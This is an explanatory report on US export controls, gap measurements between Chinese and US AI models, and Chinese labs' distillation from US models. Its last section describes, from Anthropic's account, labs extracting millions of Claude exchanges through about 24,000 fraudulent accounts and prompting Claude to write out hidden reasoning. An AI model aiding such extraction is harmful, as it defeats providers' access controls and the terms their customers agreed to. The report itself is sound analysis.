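# Can Chinese AI Labs Keep Advancing Without US Models, Chips and Research?

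## What has the United States cut off, and what is the question?

A few companies in the United States and China build the world's frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. These two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power ("compute") used to develop and run such models, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The Chinese companies have relied on the American ones in several ways. They train on chips that the US firm Nvidia designs, read papers that US laboratories publish, hire people who studied or worked in the United States, and in some cases train their own models on the answers of US models. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, and the best-known US AI companies refuse Chinese customers. People who follow the field disagree sharply about how much this holds back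 the Chinese labs, partly because they use the word "progress" for several different outcomes.

Six Chinese developers matter most. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, began at Tsinghua University, and MiniMax is a start-up in Shanghai. The other two are much larger businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance owns TikTok. No start-up can match Alibaba's capital spending, which was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the three months to September 2026, according to the news report *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

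Most of these labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba released more than 100 of them from a single Qwen generation in 2024, and how Zhipu and Moonshot have since moved towards openness.

### How a lab makes a model, and what it needs from abroad

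A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the lab runs a huge body of text through the model, has it predict each successive word fragment, and adjusts the parameters slightly after every error. This takes thousands of chips weeks or months. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but follows instructions poorly.

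Engineers fix that in post-training, first by training the model on examples of good answers. Then, especially for mathematics and programming, they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Running a model to produce answers is called inference. Labs do this to serve users, but it also takes up a good part of post-training because the model has to produce all those attempts, so a chip shortage affects a lab at every stage. Many Chinese labs reduce the computation they need with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model's parameters for each piece of text.

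The four kinds of dependence matter at different stages of developing a model. Labs need chips at every stage. The outputs of US models are useful mainly in post-training, where a lab can have a stronger model write out solutions and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Published research supplies the methods, and experienced people know which published methods work.

### Chips: from the first controls to the H200

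The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending listed goods or technology abroad. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making them. The rule set limits on a chip's speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip with links slow enough to stay under the limit. Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained R1 and its predecessor V3 on H800s.

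BIS closed that opening a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the new rules, in force from 17 November 2023, which kept the licensing requirement for all of China and tried to close the loopholes. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes far more slowly but has fast memory, so it suits inference better than training. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need, to the controls. In January 2025 it put Zhipu on the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell the company any US technology.

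After that the policy tightened, then loosened. In April 2025 the Trump administration demanded licences for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on stock it could no longer sell. By July the administration had relented. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip that is good for both training and inference. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, put this into effect by easing the review of licence applications for certain chips. The conditions in the Federal Register text include a cap on shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely. The US government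 took a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the country on their way from Taiwan.

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, the owner of WeChat, and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). They covered chips from Nvidia and AMD.

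Few of these chips reached Chinese data centres. In July 2026 the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong and several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong were held up because the Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on US technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The article also puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October. That would be $4,000 each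 for 600,000 chips, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales or the count is too high.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. As of December 2026, US policy still allows H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia is not selling them there and the Chinese government is holding back imports. US policy still bars sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China, and Congress may write that into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip measures to the annual defence bill, one of which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A senior House Republican released the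 text of the bill on 8 December, but it is not yet law (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

### Renting chips abroad: the rule of November 2026

A Chinese lab can train models on chips outside China. Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a third country. BIS restated this rule in May 2026 guidance, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. A Chinese company therefore could not freely buy restricted chips for a building in Malaysia, but it could rent them there. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that the export rules did not cover selling computing time through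 the cloud. Some Chinese companies rented chips from Megaspeed, a Singapore firm now under investigation for allegedly diverting chips to China.

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close this route, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS rule. The most detailed account is Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The main provisions are these:

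- An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world if it knows that they will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot split a large cluster across sites to stay under the threshold. A change of use after the original export counts as well.
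- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from the start date, which runs to 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt, subject to monthly reports.
- Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in the embargoed countries, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

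The threshold of 12 million units is low, equivalent to roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 units each. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have nearly the same rating, and that was a cheap run even at the time. But recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, as Stan (2026) points out in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption matters to ByteDance, whose main business is recommending videos.

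How much the rule will restrict depends on things nobody can know yet. It requires licences rather than imposing a ban, and BIS could grant many or almost none. The requirement falls on suppliers who "know" how their chips will be used, so buyers could evade it through shell companies, and suppliers could avoid asking. Morrison Foerster's lawyers also call some of the bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre deals contestable. The Chinese government promised "necessary measures" in response, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026).

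### Model outputs, research and people

US companies acted to restrict access to model outputs before their government did. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and in July 2024 it began to block access from there to its API, which lets customers pay to use a model over the internet without having a copy of it. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own ban to companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. Both companies' terms also forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, though US officials accuse several Chinese labs of doing so.

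In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones. They write that the order was, at least ostensibly, a response to the models' hacking ability. It did not specifically target China, and customers in allied countries also lost access. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The order changed little directly for Chinese labs, since Anthropic already refused to serve them, but it showed that the US government can cut off access to models as well as chips.

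The United States has no export rule in force for model weights. The Biden administration wrote one in January 2025 as part of a worldwide licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and the November 2026 rule formally deleted the control on weights.

Published research is the least restricted of the four. US export rules do not cover published information, so a researcher in Hangzhou can read a paper from California on the day it appears. Access is limited instead by what US labs choose to publish.

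Restrictions on people are older and narrower. Since June 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the country if they have ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. The October 2022 chip controls required US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Neither measure stops a Chinese AI researcher in California from returning to China to work for DeepSeek.

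### Improve, keep pace, catch up

A Chinese lab improves if its models get better over time. The lag is the time between the release of a US model and the release of a Chinese model that performs as well. The lab keeps pace if the lag stays constant, and has caught up if the lag shrinks to zero.

A lab can keep improving and still fall further behind, as an invented example shows. Suppose a US lab and a Chinese lab start level, and each learns every year to get three times as much out of a chip. The US lab also triples its number of chips each year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. Export controls limit the Chinese lab to 50 per cent more chips a year, so its effective compute grows 4.5-fold. After two years, the Chinese lab has far better models and about 20 times the effective compute it began with, but the US lab has 81 times. If performance follows effective compute, the Chinese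 lab is about four months behind after one year and nearly eight months behind after two. The controls slowed the Chinese lab without stopping its progress. Anyone who looked only at its models would miss the growing lag and conclude that the controls had failed.

In July 2026 the British and US governments' AI testing bodies measured Kimi K3's hacking ability and found that it had improved on earlier open-weight models but not caught up with the most capable closed ones, Woodward and Rogoyski report. On a test built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, up from 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code, but the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. This is one benchmark of one skill, and the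 testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The scores are also not enough to determine whether chip controls caused the gap.

### Two views

Some people think that losing these inputs would slow Chinese labs badly. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, says that Chinese AI firms still depend heavily on the most advanced Nvidia chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to chips in overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, which gives an idea of how much the November rule puts at risk. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of Tencent's next models. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports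 all three statements. People who hold this view also tend to argue that a lab can follow a stronger model closely by training on its answers, but has a much harder time once it loses access to them.

The opposing view is that Chinese labs can now progress on their own and that restrictions speed up the search for substitutes. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years against giving up the Chinese market and called doing so "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had a commercial interest in that market; Jin and colleagues offer more disinterested evidence. Around major US policy events, Chinese developers increased their copying of open-source language-model projects for further work by about 0.14 copies per project per week, against 0.01 for US developers, and after 2022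 Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute. This evidence is correlational and measures activity, not the quality of the resulting models. Lau also supports this view. In the same earnings call, he said that Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips over the longer run and that the domestic industry was "progressing very fast". This is consistent with the setback he described, which concerns Tencent's next models, because his optimism concerns later ones.

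## How far behind are Chinese models, and is the gap closing?

It is hard to measure how many months Chinese models are behind US models. Two models almost never get the same score, and a Chinese model may match a recent US model at programming but a much older one at mathematics. Any estimate depends on which tests are used and how the results are combined, and those choices can change the estimate by several months.

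*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), describes some ways to measure the lag when no US model has exactly the same score as a Chinese one. Counting from the nearest lower-scoring US model overstates the lag, while counting from the nearest higher-scoring one understates it. Another method is to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure how many months apart the lines reach the same score. Trend lines reduce the effect of individual release dates, but they are slow to show a real change in the rate of progress. All these methods estimate how long ago US models performed as well as Chinese models do now. Estimating how long Chinese labs will need to match today's best US model requires a forecast, and that time will be longer than the measured lag if Chinese models improve more slowly than US ones.

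### How CAISI gets from test scores to months

The US government's estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) published its test results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026.

CAISI borrowed its method from school exams. When pupils answer questions of very different difficulty, the raw percentage of correct answers is a poor guide to ability. Item response theory, a statistical technique from psychology, takes the whole grid of right and wrong answers and estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is, both at once. CAISI treats models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. It assumes that the probability p of a model solving a task is

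p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the model solves the task half the time.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ). The difficulty, δ, cancels out in the ratio of two models' odds on the same task, so the method assumes that a model with three times another's odds on an easy task also has three times the odds on a hard one.

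CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It scaled the fitted capabilities so that each 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task. Then it plotted the scores against release dates and fitted a trend line to each country's best models.

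DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28 points. At threefold odds per 200 points, the 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. CAISI has since described the scale as tenfold odds per 400 points, which would make it 14 times. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, from August 2025, and the two trend lines were also about eight months apart.

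CAISI applied nearly the same method to GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places it level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months, and level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of about four. The results behind both assessments, in per cent, are these:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
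|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; unpublished) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; mostly unpublished) | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad-level science) | 74 | 75 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
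| Three school mathematics contests | 96–97 | 96–99 | 92–95 | 96–100 |

These percentages look milder than odds of 12 to 1, partly because each is an average over easy and hard tasks. Suppose DeepSeek solves the hard half of a test's tasks 10 per cent of the time and the easy half 90 per cent of the time, for an average of 50 per cent. A model with 12.5 times the odds would solve 58 per cent of the hard half and 99 per cent of the easy half, for an average of 79 per cent. The actual results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are similar. On SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, DeepSeek came closer to GPT-5.5 than a 460-point gap implies.

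### Objections to CAISI's estimate

CAISI belongs to the department that writes the chip controls, so it is fair to ask whether its tests make Chinese models look worse than they are. DeepSeek's technical report puts V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and that V4 fell behind on tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report. Committing in advance prevents CAISI from picking tests by their results, but the set could still happen to suit US models. Outsiders also cannot rerun PortBench while CAISI keeps it unpublished, though keeping a test unpublished is the only way to be fairly sure that no lab has trained on it.

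The weighting of the tests also affects the estimated gap. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine that CAISI ran on V4, so it makes up a whole domain by itself, while three mathematics contests on which every model scored nearly full marks share another. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract reasoning test. The change of tests, as well as a better Chinese model, may therefore help explain why the estimated gap fell from eight months to six between the two assessments.

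V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by the widest margin on the hacking test, but its score there is partly an estimate. CAISI ran only some of the tasks and filled in the rest with its statistical model.

CAISI also capped the text a model could read and write during a task at 1 million "weighted tokens" (word fragments) on PortBench and the hacking puzzles, and at half that on SWE-Bench Verified. A model that needs to reason at greater length reaches the cap sooner. Every model had the same limits and used tools through the same software. That makes the comparison fair for equal amounts of text, but less fair to a model whose text is much cheaper.

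A faulty installation is a less likely explanation for V4's result, because CAISI ran the model on rented Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

The method gives each model a single number, so it cannot show how the lag varies by skill, as it does in CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2. CAISI chose this version of item response theory because it was simple and predicted results well. A different choice of tests could plausibly take a month or two off the eight-month lag for V4. It would be hard to reduce the lag to DeepSeek's figure of two months, because V4 scored about 200 points below Opus 4.6, which means the older Opus model had about three times V4's odds of solving a given task.

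### Other measures, up to July 2026

Epoch AI, a US research institute, combines benchmark results in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the figure mostly describes Chinese labs, but it leaves out closed Chinese models and isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of seven months. Four months also looks like the low end of what Epoch's scores support. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November, which puts K2.6 between five and eight months behind. Each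 score is uncertain by several points, enough to change the estimated lag by months in either direction.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures only hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier, so CAISI's partly estimated hacking score for V4 seems slightly too low. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months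 older and was behind the frontier in hacking even when it was new. AISI puts less weight on these results because it has few such networks. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

Moonshot then released Kimi K3 on 16 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran it on the same simulated network, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so in six and seven. The way K3 was hosted limited the two institutes to a few tests, including the one on Chrome flaws, and they called the results preliminary.

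K3 looked much closer to the frontier at general tasks. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index, with 57 points, three below the leader (*Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). The analyst scaling01 estimated from that score that K3 was about a month and a half behind, or nearly three months by trend lines. scaling01 then estimated K3's score on Epoch's index from early results and got a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or six by trend lines. On that index, the Chinese trend would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after that model's launch.

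scaling01 prefers Epoch's index because it takes account of how hard each benchmark is. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights by hand, and at that time agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 per cent of the total. Moonshot's own comparison was also selective. Its 35 benchmarks, on which K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, included 24 tests of vision and agent work, and none of hacking or of working with very long texts. In early results on Epoch's hard mathematics benchmark, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

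The smallest published gaps are percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the best US model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on a public leaderboard. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the difference at about 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". These percentages are a poor guide to how many months behind Chinese models are. Public leaderboards commonly ask users which of two answers they prefer and turn the votes into chess-style ratings. A percentage difference between such ratings has no natural meaning, because it depends on where the scale starts. Ratings of 1,500 and 1,460 are 2.7 per cent apart. Add 1,000 points to both and the difference shrinks to 1.6 per cent, although users still prefer the stronger model about 56 per cent of the time.

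### The gap widens in the autumn of 2026

On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its index. The best open-weight model had trailed the leader by 3 points in the old version. In the new one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, a gap of 12. The models had not changed, so the 9 extra points came from the change in tests.

The gap has grown again since then, this time because of new models. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November and leads with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The best Chinese score in early December was 47, for a model MiniMax had just released, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*. So the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in about six weeks. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), also separates the effect of new tests from that of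 new models, and reports that the gap was 4 points in January under the tests then in use.

The gap widened by 15 points, from 3 to 18. Nine of those points came with the new tests and 6 with new US models. The 6-point figure is more reliable because it compares gaps measured on nearly the same tests, while the 9-point figure compares gaps on the old and new indexes, whose points are different units. If anything, the 6-point figure makes Chinese progress look better than it was. The best Chinese score rose by only one point, to 47, and even that may come from a small revision of the index, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's own score rose from 46 in October to 47 now.

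Release timing can distort such comparisons, since a gap measured just after a batch of US launches will look wide. But Chinese labs also released new models, with Zhipu launching GLM-5.4 on 2 December and MiniMax launching M4 the next day. M4 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 19 for M3, according to 凤凰网's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). MiniMax's Ryan Lee said that the next version, M4.1, would narrow the gap with Claude Opus 5.5, which was already leading the index in October, but he did not promise that M4.1 would surpass it.

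The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute, found a similar ranking when it evaluated more than 30 models. It published the results on 9 December. According to 每经网's *中国信通院全球大模型测试结果公布 MiniMax M4是前10中唯一的国产大模型* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 came first and MiniMax M4 was the only Chinese model in the top ten. An American choice of tests is unlikely to explain this result.

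Nobody has yet carefully converted the December scores into a lag in months. The most recent figure is a lag of up to nine months, reported in late November in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). That would be within the range Epoch found for 2023 to 2025. The gap probably narrowed between 2025 and July 2026 and has probably widened since. Over the three years as a whole, Chinese labs have improved very quickly and roughly kept pace, several months behind, but none of the broader measures shows them catching up.

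### Why the measures disagree

Chinese models tend to come closest to US models on tests that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 came within 4 points of Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks are public, but was 18 points behind it on the unpublished PortBench. The gap on Artificial Analysis's index jumped after the company raised the share of the index with private questions or held-back answers to 60 per cent in October.

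Part of the difference may well arise because Chinese labs train towards the public tests, either deliberately or because the questions have leaked into their data. But the October change also brought in harder and longer tasks. The gap was widest on two tests that, as far as one can tell from the published weights, are not among the private ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37 per cent against the leader's 68 on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions, and 34 against 63 on Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of research tasks. Training towards public tests therefore cannot explain the whole difference.

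Estimates of the gap also vary with task length. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated network, where a model has to keep a plan going over dozens of steps. AISI cautions that a model which stalls partway may lack either the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. There are exceptions to the pattern, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents working on a computer's command line, where Kimi K3.1 Pro led every US model in October with 67 per cent.

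Results also depend on the budget for running a model. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much. That range is wider than the gap between the best US and Chinese models. In AISI's tests, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a comparison at equal cost would have given DeepSeek about 70 times as many tokens.

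Chinese models' lower prices were until recently a good argument that equal token limits understate what they can do, but that argument has weakened. MiniMax M4 costs $1.74 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, far less than the $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2, but 虎嗅 points out that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 for $1.01. A customer with a small budget would now get a better and cheaper model from the United States.

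All these lags count from the date of release, but labs finish models before they release them. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so counting from completion could move the lag either way. The analyst scaling01 thinks it would lengthen the lag, perhaps by a month, because US labs spend more time on safety testing. In July, scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up mainly because US labs were holding back their strongest models, and that it would no longer seem so once GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 came out. Both were out by late October. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still only 3 points behind on the index's old tests, but the gap was four times as wide on the new ones, so whether the prediction came true depends on which version of the index one trusts.

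## How do Chinese labs use the outputs of US models?

Chinese labs put questions to US models and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. A lab several months behind the frontier always has a stronger model to learn from. People disagree about how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation, but it is clearly common, because Chinese researchers describe it in their own papers.

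### How distillation works

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small example that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model to help build a set of 10,750 bilingual training examples. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on that set.

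The training step works like pretraining, except that the weaker model (the "student") learns to predict answers that the stronger model (the "teacher") generated. With enough examples, the student learns the teacher's facts and its way of breaking a problem into steps. It also learns the teacher's mistakes, so labs filter the answers before training. Software can often filter answers in mathematics and programming by checking the results, but a person or another model has to judge the quality of an essay or a piece of advice.

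"Distillation" used to mean something narrower. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a way to compress a large model into a small one by having the student match all of the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so at each point in a text this kind of training reduces

−Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. A lab that sees only the teacher's written answer knows which token the teacher chose, w*, but not the probabilities. It can only reduce

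−log q(w*)

Suppose the teacher gives "food" a probability of 60 per cent and "water" 30 per cent after "Take this medicine with". With the 2015 method, the student learns both numbers from one example. With text alone, the student gets only one word from each answer, perhaps "food", and needs many answers to the same prompt to learn that "water" is half as likely. Averaged over enough answers, the second formula gives the same result as the first.

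In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, explains that companies that sell access to their models do not reveal the probabilities that the 2015 method needs. He thinks "synthetic data", meaning training data that a model has written, is a better name for what labs do now. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, however, can read its probabilities directly.

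### Reasoning, cleaning, grading and demonstrations

Chinese labs also want the reasoning behind a model's answers, which US companies often hide, partly because it makes such good training material. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind them. This produces worked solutions in bulk, though the reasoning Claude writes may differ from the reasoning that originally led to the answer.

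*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that labs also use US models to clean data, both by removing duplicates and junk from text before pretraining and by finding subtle reasoning errors in the examples used later in training. Lambert considers most distillation fairly harmless work of this sort, in which a lab uses a lot of computation to get a small amount of good training text.

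Reinforcement learning requires a grade for every attempt. A simple program can check a sum, but CNAS points out that only a very capable model can judge whether another model has translated a large piece of software into a different programming language with every feature intact. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria. A model can learn from these scores without seeing any text that Claude wrote. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek ran live training this way, because its access to Claude was spread over too many accounts.

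In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts at tasks, as Lambert notes, and generating those attempts takes up most of the computation. A Chinese lab can therefore use a US model to supply tasks and grade attempts, but it must generate the attempts on chips that it owns or rents.

Chinese labs seem to want demonstrations of coding and tool use most. A model working as an agent opens files, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for dozens of steps. Programmers publish a lot of finished code but rarely a record of every command they typed while writing it, so the web contains few good examples of this process. Anthropic says that MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use, while Moonshot also wanted data analysis, image understanding and the operation of a computer through its screen. More unusually, DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive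 versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to teach its own models to steer away from censored topics.

### How much text did they collect?

Anthropic published these accusations on 23 February 2026. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and a reply, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1 per cent.

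Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each and arrived at a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. The same assumption gives these amounts for each lab:

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 10,000–25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |

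Lambert's total is 7.5 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens of example answers that the Allen Institute used in the first part of post-training for its open model Olmo 3. That is enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. CNAS compares the total with the equivalent data for DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. It says that even if the three labs had divided the text between them, each share would be larger "by orders of magnitude". That is an exaggeration, because a third of Lambert's total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or roughly 8 to 21 times R1's data. The labs also collected different amounts, and DeepSeek's share comes to less than R1's data. Lambert expected that share to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

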